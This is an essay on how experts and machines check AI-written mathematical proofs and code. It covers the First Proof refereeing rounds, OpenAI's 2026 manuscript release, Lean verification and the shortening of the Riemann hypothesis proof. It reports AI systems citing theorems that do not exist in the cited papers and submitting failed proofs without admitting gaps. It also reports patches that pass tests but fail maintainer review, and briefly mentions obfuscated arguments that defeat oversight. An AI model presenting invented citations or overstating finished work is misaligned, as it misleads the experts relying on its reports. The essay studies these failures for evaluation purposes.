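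Other errors were easier to find by looking up the references. Larry Guth, a geometer at MIT, contributed a problem that no system solved. ChatGPT's answer deduced the result in a few steps from a theorem it attributed to one of Guth's earlier papers. The paper contains no such theorem, and the supposed theorem was essentially the statement ChatGPT had to prove. In an answer about probability, neither of the two main lemmas appeared in the cited sources, and one would have implied a form of an open conjecture.

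The referees sometimes struggled to decide how serious a gap was. ProofCouncil's answer to the matroid problem relied on a claim presented as already in the literature. The referees found that the claim wasn't there, but thought it was probably true. They spent a lot of time looking for a proof, came up with some ideas, and debated whether to reject the answer or ask for major revisions. For another ProofCouncil answer, about von Neumann algebras, a referee estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to fix everything, even though the approach was right.

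A correct answer could also be hard to check. All three referees accepted UCLA's solution to a problem about lattices as complete, but one complained that its technical arguments were so "interleaved and unmotivated" that checking them line by line was difficult. Another found that ChatGPT's solution to the same problem followed the human one "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". Diagrams are normal for two of the problems, in geometry and topology, but none of the answers to those problems included one.

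These errors were easier to find than those in the obfuscated arguments that worried Barnes and Christiano, where even an expert can't tell which step is wrong. A specialist usually knows in advance which part of a problem is hard and can go straight to that part of the answer. The referees could also refer to the human solution, which they couldn't do with an open problem. They repeatedly compare the AI answers with it in their reports, and one referee of the Möbius problem was evidently Schwartz himself. A referee who has seen a correct proof knows which difficulty any other proof has to overcome.

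Several of the harnesses' rejected answers included an admission that they were incomplete, which saved the referees from having to find the gap. The organisers' summaries mention no such admission in any of ChatGPT's five failed answers. OpenAI's prompt may have discouraged such admissions, since it included the instruction "do not return until a complete proof is achieved", which leaves the model no acceptable way to report failure.

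### Negative scores in October

For the third round, the organisers changed the scoring to discourage wrong answers. Referees gave separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution (credit to earlier work). Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and an answer counted as correct if its average was at least 0.5. A blank answer or an admitted partial result scored 0. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) says this makes the burden of reading an incorrect proof part of the evaluation. If a wrong proof scores −1 and a right one scores 1, a system gains on average from submitting a proof only if the proof is more than 50% likely to be right.

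First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists five systems, and again the referees did not know which system had written each answer. Human proofs of the ten new problems could now be up to 12 pages. First Proof (2026) announced on 14 October that ProofCouncil had solved nine problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seven. MerLean, another academic harness, solved four, and Siege, an Anthropic harness that used Claude Opus 5.5, solved three. Humanize, which used the freely downloadable model Kimi K3, solved none.

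Siege was the only system reported to have withheld answers. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), it declined to submit answers to five of the ten problems. The referees therefore had only two unsuccessful Siege answers to read, compared with three from GPT-6 Astra and ten from Humanize. But Siege's submissions weren't more reliable than Astra's: three out of five passed, compared with seven out of ten. With so few problems this is weak evidence, but it suggests that withholding answers doesn't help much unless a system is also good at judging its own proofs.

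The writing was still weak. About a third of ProofCouncil's answers got a negative average score for exposition, although four got full marks. The referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers and in seven of ProofCouncil's. These figures fit the training experiments, where rewarding correct answers did little to improve clarity. It is hard to tell whether exposition improved between June and October, because the June referees did not score it separately, but the organisers found that the leading models cited the literature substantially better than before.

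*From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the two rounds, since both the problems and the scoring changed. Still, the models that First Proof tested in June were out of date by October, and AI companies have since released stronger models than those tested in October. GPT-6 Astra's ten answers cost $36 in total, down from $117 for its predecessor's. At $3.60 an answer, producing a proof costs far less than having two experts read it.

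Using another model as the grader can save experts' time. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* describes a harness called Ansatz that attempted the same ten problems, with a second language model comparing its results with the published answers. The paper states that this was not a review of the proofs. When a problem asks for a proof of a given statement, such a comparison can't distinguish a valid argument from one that only looks valid.

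### What OpenAI released on 6 October

OpenAI's manuscripts came from an unreleased internal model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. The results ranged from number theory to theoretical computer science, where they included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%. By that count, the model fully solved about 230 problems, or 6% of those it was given. Each result took on average about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, which are often easier to check than general proofs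 because it may be enough to examine one object.

OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems and OpenAI published 372 results, so the reliability of those results depends heavily on how OpenAI rejected bad proofs. If the model had written a plausible but wrong proof for each of the roughly 3,600 problems it failed to solve, and OpenAI's checks had caught 99% of them, about 36 wrong results would still have got through, about a tenth of the number published. The true number could be much lower, since a good model will often recognize that it has failed. But when a model solves only a small share of the problems it attempts, even very good checks can leave a noticeable share of errors in the published results.

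OpenAI wrote in its notes on the collection that the manuscripts were at different stages of verification and that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", as quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). Mathematicians who advised the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*.

### The first days of checking

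Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew the three less than 24 hours after release. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Verge, attributes the withdrawals to a sign error, meaning a plus where there should have been a minus or the reverse. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 other manuscripts that had needed repairs, which they say is normal in frontier mathematics.

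In total, 17 of the 722 manuscripts (2.4%) had an acknowledged problem after four days. The actual error rate is unknown, because nobody recorded which papers people had read in that time, or how closely. The most famous problems surely got most of the attention. A paper without a reported error may be correct, or it may have had no careful readers. In June, First Proof's referees found serious faults in 22 of 39 answers, but those answers came from older models and included every failed attempt, whereas OpenAI published only a selection.

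Some of the manuscripts also depend on one another, so one mistake can affect several results. OpenAI's collection includes a 62-page paper on a version of Hilbert's tenth problem that asks whether an algorithm can always decide if an equation has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other new results in the release, and nobody had confirmed either of them when Leech and colleagues wrote. Even if a referee found no errors in the paper, its theorem would remain unconfirmed until someone had checked those results too.

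Experts sometimes recognized the ideas in a proof quickly. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected signed comments from mathematicians in the first days. Roman Sauer found that the solutions to two very different problems used a trick of his own, which replaces a geometric space with a related object from the study of dynamical systems. He had used it in a recent paper and was "stunned" to see it in such unexpected places. Already knowing the main idea of a proof makes it easier to understand, but Sauer was commenting on the ideas and had not refereed the two papers.

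### Whether the Lean statements match the papers

Signal Desk reports that 300 main results from the 719 manuscripts left after the withdrawals, about 42%, came with a complete Lean proof. A Lean proof should rule out the kind of sign error that led to the three withdrawals, so the main risk for these 300 results is that the formal statements don't match the original problems. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that they did.

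The best evidence on this is still the Xena blog's count of about 38 mismatches among 290 theorems, or 13%. If the same share applies to all 300, the proportion of manuscripts whose main theorem has a Lean proof falls from 42% to about 36%. The mismatched theorems may still be correct, because the code may prove an important part of the paper and the rest of the argument may be fine. But someone who assumed that a paper's Lean code meant a machine had checked its headline result would have been mistaken about one time in eight.

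Developers can make this check easier by listing exactly what a human checker needs to read. OpenAI had already published a smaller set of results in August 2026, with a file that listed 12 main theorems, the exact name and location of each one in the Lean code, and the axioms it used. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a reader therefore had 12 statements to compare instead of 249 pages. A list like this doesn't guarantee that the statements are right. The same file described the work as "agent-reviewed", which meant that AI agents had reviewed it and human peer review had not begun.

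### A nine-line statement and a 199-page proof

The most celebrated paper in the release concerns the Riemann zeta function, a function of complex numbers that governs how the prime numbers are spaced. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the points where this function equals zero all have a real part between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that the real part is always 1/2. Before October 2026, mathematicians could exclude these zeros only from a region near the edge of this range that narrows as the imaginary part grows. OpenAI's paper proves that none of them has a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8. The number of primes up to *x* therefore differs from the standard estimate by at most roughly *x* to the power 7/8. For *x* = 10⁸⁰, that is about 10⁷⁰, compared with about 10⁴⁰ if the Riemann hypothesis is true.

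The paper is 199 pages long, but Leech and colleagues note that its formal statement takes up nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function. Leaving out the proof, the claim about the zeta function could be written even more briefly:

```
theorem zero_free_strip (s : ℂ) (hs : 7 / 8 < s.re) :
    riemannZeta s ≠ 0
```

Here `s` is a complex number and `s.re` is its real part, so the statement is that the zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. To know whether the result is true, a reader has to check this statement, confirm that `riemannZeta` is the usual function, and trust the kernel. Many people have used Mathlib's definition, so an error there is unlikely. The rest takes a few minutes but requires care. If somebody had typed 8/7 instead of 7/8, the theorem would look almost the same, and Lean would accept a short proof of it because textbooks already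 prove that there are no zeros with real part above 1.

Leech and colleagues add that someone outside OpenAI had already repeated the Lean check. So within four days of its release, this result was better confirmed than many published theorems are after months of peer review, although hardly anyone can have read the proof properly.

Understanding why the zeros stay out of that region is a separate task. The 199-page paper introduces a new sieve, a method of counting numbers by removing those with certain divisors. Its stated contribution is to make two existing methods of comparison compatible. Anyone who wants to use the sieve on another problem has to work through much of the paper. The mathematician Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined someone would prove this theorem without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. That is a reason to study the argument, since it must get around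 an obstacle that experts had thought unavoidable.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November made the distinction sharper. If all the zeros have real part 1/2, then none has a real part above 7/8, so mathematicians no longer need OpenAI's paper to know that its theorem about the zeta function is true. Any value the paper's 199 pages still have for that theorem is in the method, which the nine-line statement doesn't describe.

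The zeta paper is atypical of the release. It concerns one of the best-known functions in mathematics, and OpenAI said it did not come from the standard procedure, so it probably took much more than three hours of computation. When a theorem depends on thousands of lines of new definitions, as the Hodge conjecture does, an expert may need as long to check the statement as to referee a short paper.

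### How much people can check

First Proof gives a rough estimate of the expert time needed to referee an AI-written proof. In June, 30 referees spent two days on 39 answers, or about 1.5 working days per answer if they were all busy throughout. In October, a similar panel spent two days on 45 answers, or about 1.3 days each. The answers were short papers on problems with known solutions, and the organisers had found suitable specialists in advance.

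Refereeing the 719 manuscripts that remained in OpenAI's release would take about 1,080 days of expert time at 1.5 days each, or about seven weeks of full-time work for a panel of 30. This estimate is almost certainly too low, because the answers in First Proof were at most 12 pages long and the zeta paper is more than 16 times that length. The panel would also need specialists in every subject, and only a few people may be qualified to judge some of the papers. If everyone relied on Lean for the 300 results that have formal proofs, more than 400 manuscripts would still need referees or formalization.

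First Proof can't establish how often experts accept a wrong proof. The organisers did not include any proofs with known errors, so if all the referees missed the same mistake, nobody would know. The referees' agreement is somewhat reassuring, but two specialists with the same training may well overlook the same subtle point. A future round could measure the error rate with little extra work by mixing a few deliberately flawed proofs with the AI answers, much as the sneaky prover supplied flawed solutions to grade-school problems.

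OpenAI's release has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The problems were open, the papers were as long as they needed to be, and nobody had a human solution for comparison, so it resembles the situation mathematicians will actually face. But there was no record of who checked what. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) summarizes Terence Tao's list of what is usually missing when companies announce such results. Companies report successes but not failures, often leave out the cost, and don't reveal how much people helped, and it may be unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature. OpenAI did better than usual on the first two, since it gave the number of problems attempted and the average computation. However, it published its prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't judge how much guidance the model had on the rest.

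*FrontierMath Erdős* avoids most refereeing by requiring Lean proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 open problems of the kind that the mathematician Paul Erdős was famous for posing, and gave five AI systems up to $300 for each problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. Because the benchmark fixes the conjectures in advance, a system can't choose an easier statement to prove. People have to check the 68 statements once, and Lean's kernel can then check any number of attempted proofs. Experts can then read just the few successful proofs, if they want to know why the results are true.

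## Proofs rewritten after they were found

A developer can also leave readability for later. An AI system finds a proof in whatever form it can, a machine checks it, and somebody then rewrites it for people. Kim and Lee's translator rewrote grade-school solutions, and several people have now tried rewriting research proofs. If rewriting takes little work, developers have little reason to slow down the search for proofs by demanding clarity from the start.

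### The Riemann hypothesis proof as released

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. He published a four-page note and an archive of Lean code, but no paper. The code also proves the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, a similar statement about the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, … *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers who unpacked the archive counted 175,187 files and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with almost no comments.

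The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, with the endorsement of the organisations behind both projects. By then dozens of people had compiled the code. But Maier wrote that nobody could explain the whole proof, including Alpöge, who admitted that he had not yet mastered large parts of it. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected distilling the ideas to take years.

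Alpöge first said there was no paper because a prose version had run to more than 250,000 pages. Three days later he called that figure a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the true length at 60,000 pages. Alpöge explained that he had not limited the length of the Lean code because he had not expected to produce anything readable, and added, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end."

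So 17 million lines was a poor estimate of how much argument the theorem needs. Alpöge had not tried to keep the proof short, so there was a lot to cut. A proof written with ordinary care would probably shrink much less when rewritten.

### Why deleting unused code removed so little

Volunteers first tried the simplest approach, deleting every theorem that the final result doesn't depend on. This removed at most about 8% of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled, according to *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), a Chinese report on the shortening. They also found that the final argument took up only 6.6% of the proof. The rest built the theory that this argument needs, much of which had never been in Mathlib.

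Nearly all of the code was therefore in use, but that doesn't mean it was necessary. Suppose one file proves that the product of three consecutive whole numbers is always divisible by 6, by showing that at least one of them is even and one is a multiple of 3. A second file cites this theorem only to conclude that the product is even. A tool that looks for unused theorems would delete nothing, because the second file cites the theorem. But if we copy the first proof into the second file, we can see that the part about multiples of 3 isn't needed.

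### How Luke Sernau shortened it

On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, posted a version with about 76,000 lines of code, which he had made with several colleagues and Claude. He said he could not reveal much about the method, but Jay quotes his outline of it. Sernau began by "unrolling definitions", replacing each defined term with what it stands for, which gave him one long, flat proof. He looked for ways to simplify it, then packed the result back into definitions and lemmas. This let him simplify across file boundaries, as in the example of the three consecutive numbers.

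He presumably unrolled the proof one part at a time, since removing all the lemmas from a proof can make it astronomically longer, as Statman and Orevkov showed.

Some parts needed a different argument. Sernau gave the example of removing everything connected with Vandiver's conjecture, a statement in algebraic number theory. This is more like simplifying a proof than tidying code. Claude wrote all of the new Lean code and its documentation, while Sernau and his colleagues supplied direction and suggestions.

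The shortening went well beyond the supporting theory. The final argument alone made up 6.6% of the original, or more than a million lines, which is about 15 times the length of the entire new version.

People could validate the new version almost immediately. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the new version's five main theorems have the same statements as in the original, so nobody had to examine their meaning again. By 26 November, Rubinstein's own checks had all passed, including a five-hour run in which six kernels accepted the proof. Anyone can therefore rewrite a Lean proof freely without putting the theorem at risk, whereas simplifying a prose proof may introduce an error, so a referee has to read the whole proof again.

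The shorter proof is also much easier to run. Jay reports that the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine. The new one takes one to two hours on a computer with 12 processor cores and 24 gigabytes of memory, if Mathlib is already compiled. Sernau released the new proof under an open licence, so other people may modify and republish it. Alpöge's archive had no licence.

It isn't clear how much computing power Anthropic used, but the job may not have needed a large budget. Jay quotes a commenter, jychang, who had been rewriting the proof alone with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol on a $100 ChatGPT subscription. When Sernau's version appeared, jychang had covered about 70% of the proof in 35,000 lines. At that rate the whole proof would have taken about 50,000 lines, fewer than Anthropic's. This is only one person's account of an unfinished project, and the missing 30% could have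 been the hardest part.

### A short edition and a readable one

Sernau's team released two editions of the proof because the shortest version was not the clearest. The compact edition has 76,000 lines of code. The readable edition has about 300,000, along with a navigation guide and much more documentation.

By Jay's figures, the readable edition is longer than the compact one mainly because it has four times as much code. Including comments and blank lines, the readable edition has 477,000 lines and the compact one 113,000. The larger total also explains the figure of about 478,000 lines that Dehaye reported. Comments and blank lines make up 37% of the readable edition and 33% of the compact one, so the readable edition isn't just the compact one with explanations added. Mathlib's contributors also accept some extra length, since most of the intermediate claims that Aryal counted there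 don't shorten a proof.

"Readable" is so far Anthropic's own description. According to Jay, Sernau stressed that only machines had verified the proof, no mathematician had read it all the way through, and no paper accompanied it. Nobody has tested whether mathematicians follow the readable edition better than the compact one.

The length of a prose version is also hard to estimate. Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages, assuming as many lines per page as in the original. But that estimate relies on the figure of 250,000 pages, which Alpöge later called a joke. With Landymore's figure of 60,000 pages, the same calculation gives about 310. Neither estimate is very reliable, because each line of the compact edition probably contains more of the argument than a line of the original.

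### Attempts to explain the proof

Two guides to the original proof appeared within days of its release. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) is an illustrated map that divides it into 14 components and links each one to the Lean code. It describes an argument in three stages:

1. The first stage constructs a combination of sums over the primes up to *x*. For any small number ε, it shows that this combination stays below *x* to the power 1/2 + 9ε throughout certain ranges of *x*, which run from *Y* to *Y* to the power 3/2 for arbitrarily large values of *Y*.
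2. The second stage shows that a zero of the zeta function with real part above 1/2 would break this bound. For example, a zero with real part 0.6 would push the combination up to about *x* to the power 0.6 somewhere in those ranges. Taking ε = 0.01 limits it to *x* to the power 0.59, so no such zero exists.
3. The third stage uses a symmetry. Each zero with real part below 1/2 has a mirror image with real part above 1/2, and the second stage has ruled those out. All the zeros in question must therefore have real part exactly 1/2.

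Number theorists already understand the second and third stages well. The difficulty is in the first, which uses chains of about √*x* "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Alpöge credits Claude with the idea of making the chain that long. Alpöge expects the idea to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

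Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, wrote the other guide with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. He released a 164-page version on 21 November, the day after the proof, and a 265-page version a day later. The guide aims to retell the argument in the style of classical number theory, for the zeta function alone. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes. This inequality seems to play the same role as the bound in the first stage above.

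According to Rubinstein, the guide reduces this inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical language, proves none of them outright, and records which facts it takes from the Lean code. It also works through the simplest case in full. A number theorist can learn from it how the parts of the proof fit together, and can rely on the Lean kernel for the thirteen hypotheses. But these hypotheses are in the new part of the proof, so they are what a mathematician would most want to understand.

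AI tools can help an expert write 265 pages about a new proof in two days, but here the explanation of the central step was still unfinished. Alpöge planned a proper write-up and talks, and TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that he wanted to simplify the argument first. Sernau's shorter proof replaced some of the original arguments, so parts of both guides may describe steps it doesn't use.

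### Three results in theoretical computer science

Three other AI-found results, all in theoretical computer science, show different ways of rewriting a proof.

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero, and the standard method takes about *n*² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of *n* places, and the standard method takes about *n*³ steps. Many researchers assumed that nobody could lower either exponent. An internal Anthropic model found a proof that lowers them to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the proof for their October 2026 paper, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*.

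For a billion numbers, *n* to the power 1.9992 is less than 2% smaller than *n*², before counting any overheads, so nobody will use the method to save time. It is valuable because it refutes the assumption and may give other researchers ideas. A readable proof therefore matters more here than for a theorem that people mainly want to cite.

The Unique Games Conjecture concerns puzzles in which each rule links two unknowns and the value of either one fixes the other. It says that even if some solution satisfies almost all the rules, finding one that satisfies more than a small fraction of them is NP-hard, which in practice means infeasible for large puzzles. OpenAI released an AI-written proof on 6 October 2026. By 18 October, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow had asked Claude for a better-written version and received one, according to a commentator quoted in a post on the social network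 Mathstodon (theHigherGeometer, 2026). The commentator found most or all of OpenAI's papers hard to read, even for experts, and wondered why OpenAI had not asked Claude for better write-ups itself.

Asking a model for a clearer version is much less work than refereeing a paper, but the only evidence that it worked here is one remark, and a clearer text may still contain a false step. OpenAI had also published a Lean version of the proof, so the case for the theorem doesn't depend on whether Claude's prose is right.

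The third result is a faster way to multiply matrices, which OpenAI published in October 2026. The method multiplies two *n*-by-*n* matrices in about *n* to the power 2.25 steps. If *n* is 10,000, that is a billion steps, again ignoring overheads, compared with a trillion for the schoolbook method. Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that outside researchers had proved the result again by late November. A second proof lets people believe the result without relying on OpenAI's text, though it may be no easier to read than the first.

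| Result | Who rewrote the proof | When | What improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Sernau, colleagues and Claude | 5 days after release | Length, and time to compile |
| 3SUM and shortest paths | Alman and Vassilevska Williams | Before they published it | Simpler proof of a stronger result |
| Unique Games Conjecture | Claude, at Fortnow's request | Within 12 days of release | Clearer writing |
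| Faster matrix multiplication | Outside researchers | Within 8 weeks of publication | Independent confirmation |

These times are upper limits on how long the rewriting took, and they don't measure how many hours people spent on it. They also come from famous problems. Hundreds of people wanted to understand the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and several started shortening it without being asked. Most of the results in OpenAI's October release will attract far fewer volunteers.

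The 3SUM proof is the only one of the four that experts simplified and published under their own names, so they can answer for the argument as well as the theorem. This approach is probably the best model for making a proof useful to other mathematicians, but it takes the most expert time, which is scarce.

### Programs that shorten Lean proofs

Researchers were already trying to automate this work on single proofs before the Riemann hypothesis was settled. *ImProver* (Ahuja, Avigad and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to rewrite a Lean proof so that it scores better on a measure the user chooses. The system shows the model how the remaining goal changes after each step, looks up relevant theorems, and returns error messages when a rewrite fails. It made proofs substantially shorter when asked for brevity, and it also improved the paper's measure of readability. Simply asking a language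 model to rewrite the proofs worked much worse.

They measured readability by the share of a proof's steps that state an intermediate claim. This favors proofs that state each claim before showing it, which helps readers, but it ignores whether the claims are useful. The padded four-line proof that *x* = 3 when *x* + *y* = 5 and *x* − *y* = 1 scores 75% because three of its steps are claims, even though one is irrelevant. The one-line version scores 0%. Optimizing the proof for this measure would therefore have the opposite effect to optimizing it for brevity, much as Sernau's two editions differ.

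*ProofOptimizer* (2025) describes how researchers trained the model that, as Aryal mentions, cuts the length of AI-written competition proofs by more than half. Reinforcement learning gave the best results when the model had a single attempt at each proof, but it made repeated attempts more alike, so extra attempts helped less. Shortening a proof in several rounds, each starting from the previous result, worked best overall.

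When a shortened proof no longer compiled, the researchers gave it to the proof-writing system Goedel-Prover-V2, along with the error messages. The system fixed the errors effectively, but the repaired proofs were even longer than the originals because it had been trained only to make proofs compile.

Shorter proofs may also help developers. In a preliminary experiment, *ProofOptimizer* found that a model trained on shortened proofs did 2% better on miniF2F, a standard set of competition problems, than one trained on the unshortened versions. The gain is small, but it suggests that a laboratory could make up for some of the effort of shortening its proofs even if no mathematician read them.

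These results help explain why the Riemann hypothesis proof shrank so much more than other proofs. LeanPolish's small edits removed at most 20% of the code from AI-written proofs, while ProofOptimizer can restructure a whole proof. Sernau, who could restructure an entire library and change the mathematics, removed over 99%. However, the starting points were very different, and in this comparison only Sernau admitted to letting his proof grow.

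### Which parts of rewriting have been cheap

Shortening Lean code and checking it again have both proved cheap, at least when an AI company does the work. Turning a prose proof into Lean has also become much cheaper. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids, in a 166-page paper. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), a post on John D. Cook's blog, starts from an old rule of thumb that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook takes a person 40 hours. If a page of a research paper takes 20 times as long, the whole paper would take

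$$166 \times 40 \times 20 = 132{,}800 \text{ hours},$$

or about 66 working years. OpenAI needed 17 hours. The factor of 20 is a guess, and the 17 hours leave out how many AI agents worked in parallel, but even a factor of 1 would give over three working years. Finding the proof, by contrast, cost millions of dollars in computing power, according to TechSpot.

However, a formalization may not match the prose it came from. Torres summarizes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who argue that the Lean proof OpenAI published for Navier–Stokes doesn't correspond to the written one. If they are right, the kernel has confirmed the theorem but not the written argument. A model that translates a flawed proof into Lean may repair it along the way. A machine can check that two Lean proofs establish the same theorem, but there is no such check for whether a Lean proof and a paper make the same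 argument.

Clearer prose seems easy to produce, if Fortnow's experience is typical, but hard to verify. Explaining new ideas still takes the most work. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shrank by a factor of more than 200 in five days, but the explanation of its central step remained unfinished, and Aaronson expected the full distillation to take years.

A laboratory that publishes a proof before rewriting it also leaves some of the work to other people. Volunteers compiled 17 million lines, built tools to trim them and began their own rewrites, but Sernau's version made much of that work redundant within a week. His description of the method gives no reason why Alpöge had to publish the long version first. Anthropic could have spared the volunteers most of this effort by delaying the release for five days.

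## Evidence from software: code review and machine-checked programs

AI systems wrote useful code before they could prove new theorems, so programmers were the first to decide how much machine-written work to accept without studying it. They usually start with automatic tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Most projects add code review, in which a person reads each proposed change before it becomes part of the program. For a few important programs, experts also use formal verification, in which they prove with a proof assistant that the code meets a written specification.

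Passing the tests is a bit like getting the right final answer to a mathematics problem, because bad work can manage it too. Suppose an online shop calculates an average price like this:

```
total = 0
for price in prices:
    total = total + price
mean = total / len(prices)
```

If the list of prices is empty, the last line divides by zero and the program crashes. A customer reports the crash on the wish-list page, and the test for the repair covers only that page. One programmer adds a special case to that page. Another moves the calculation into a shared function, `average`, which handles empty lists, and uses it everywhere. Both repairs pass the test, but a careful reviewer would send the first one back because the page that averages customers' ratings can still crash in the same way.

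### Test-passing code that maintainers would reject

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured how often AI-written code passes its tests but fails review (METR, 2026). It used patches (proposed changes to a program) that five AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects. The benchmark grades patches only by running tests. METR paid four active maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 patches for three of these projects. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

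The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and this time accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic grader. Without it, the gap was 35 points. METR concluded that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests.

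The adjustment is uncertain because the 68% is based on only 47 human patches. That gives it a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which METR left out of its error bars. If the true figure were 55%, the average gap would be about 16 points, and if it were 81%, about 30. So the gap is real, but its size is less certain than the 24-point estimate suggests.

First Proof has no baseline of this kind, because its referees did not grade the human proofs blind. If specialists would also send back a third of the proofs that journals accept, the 22 failed answers in June would look less bad. The organisers could test this by mixing some human proofs with the AI ones.

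Some of the gap has nothing to do with readability. METR's maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection, and sometimes it was that the patch had not fixed the issue or had broken other code. The reason closest to readability was poor code quality, which included verbose code and failure to follow the project's standards.

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 61 and 63 patches that passed the tests, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality. Claude Opus 4 had produced 60 passing patches, and Sonnet 4.5 improved on it mostly in quality. Models that are about equally good at writing working code can therefore differ a lot in how acceptable that code is, so developers can probably improve either correctness or quality without giving up much of the other.

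Each model had a single attempt and no chance to revise its work after a review, which made the comparison harder on the models than real life. METR also made it easier by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests. METR thinks better prompting might fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study, Sonnet 4.5, is now several generations old. METR found weak evidence that the gap was widening by about 10 points a year, but this result disappeared when it counted only models that were the best available when they were released.

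### Writing down in advance what a maintainer wants

Having a maintainer read every patch is slow. The company Cognition instead has maintainers write down their requirements beforehand. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argued that coding models should no longer get much credit for correct code, and that the useful test is whether a maintainer would merge it into the project. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that more than 20 leading open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task on the second version of this benchmark, using projects they maintain.

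According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the earlier version graded each patch with hidden tests and a checklist written by maintainers. The checklist covered whether the patch worked, broke anything else, had clean style and followed the project's conventions. The new version largely keeps this method. Each checklist item has a weight, and some items are blocking, so a patch that fails any one of those scores 0. A patch that meets every blocking item and items worth 80% of the weight scores 0.8.

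Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 49.1%, in the comparison in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). This doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 49.1% of its patches. The score would be about the same if, for example, 60% of the patches met all the blocking requirements and those patches averaged 0.82.

FrontierCode's instructions deliberately omit details. Cognition contrasts them with a task from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose prompt lists exactly which features to build, which to leave out and how fast the program must run. In FrontierCode, a model has to infer that it should reuse existing functions, follow the project's conventions and write tests that catch real bugs. The checklists also reward thoroughness. If the same bug occurs in two places and the prompt mentions only one, a thorough model fixes both, as the shared `average`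 function does in the shop.

Scores fell for every model that Cognition compared on the old and new versions, but by very different amounts:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |

Opus 5.5 was less than 5 points ahead of Cognition's own model, SWE-2, on the old version and almost 22 points ahead on the new one. The wider gap can't be attributed entirely to the stricter checklists, because the new tasks are also bigger, with reference solutions that change 67% more files.

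A checklist can only include faults that somebody thought of. Human acceptance of code is also an imperfect standard, though a useful one. In 80% of the new tasks, the model solution differs from the code the project originally merged, and Cognition says its audits often found subtle edge cases in that code. In one audit, an AI agent found a security hole in the code a project was already using.

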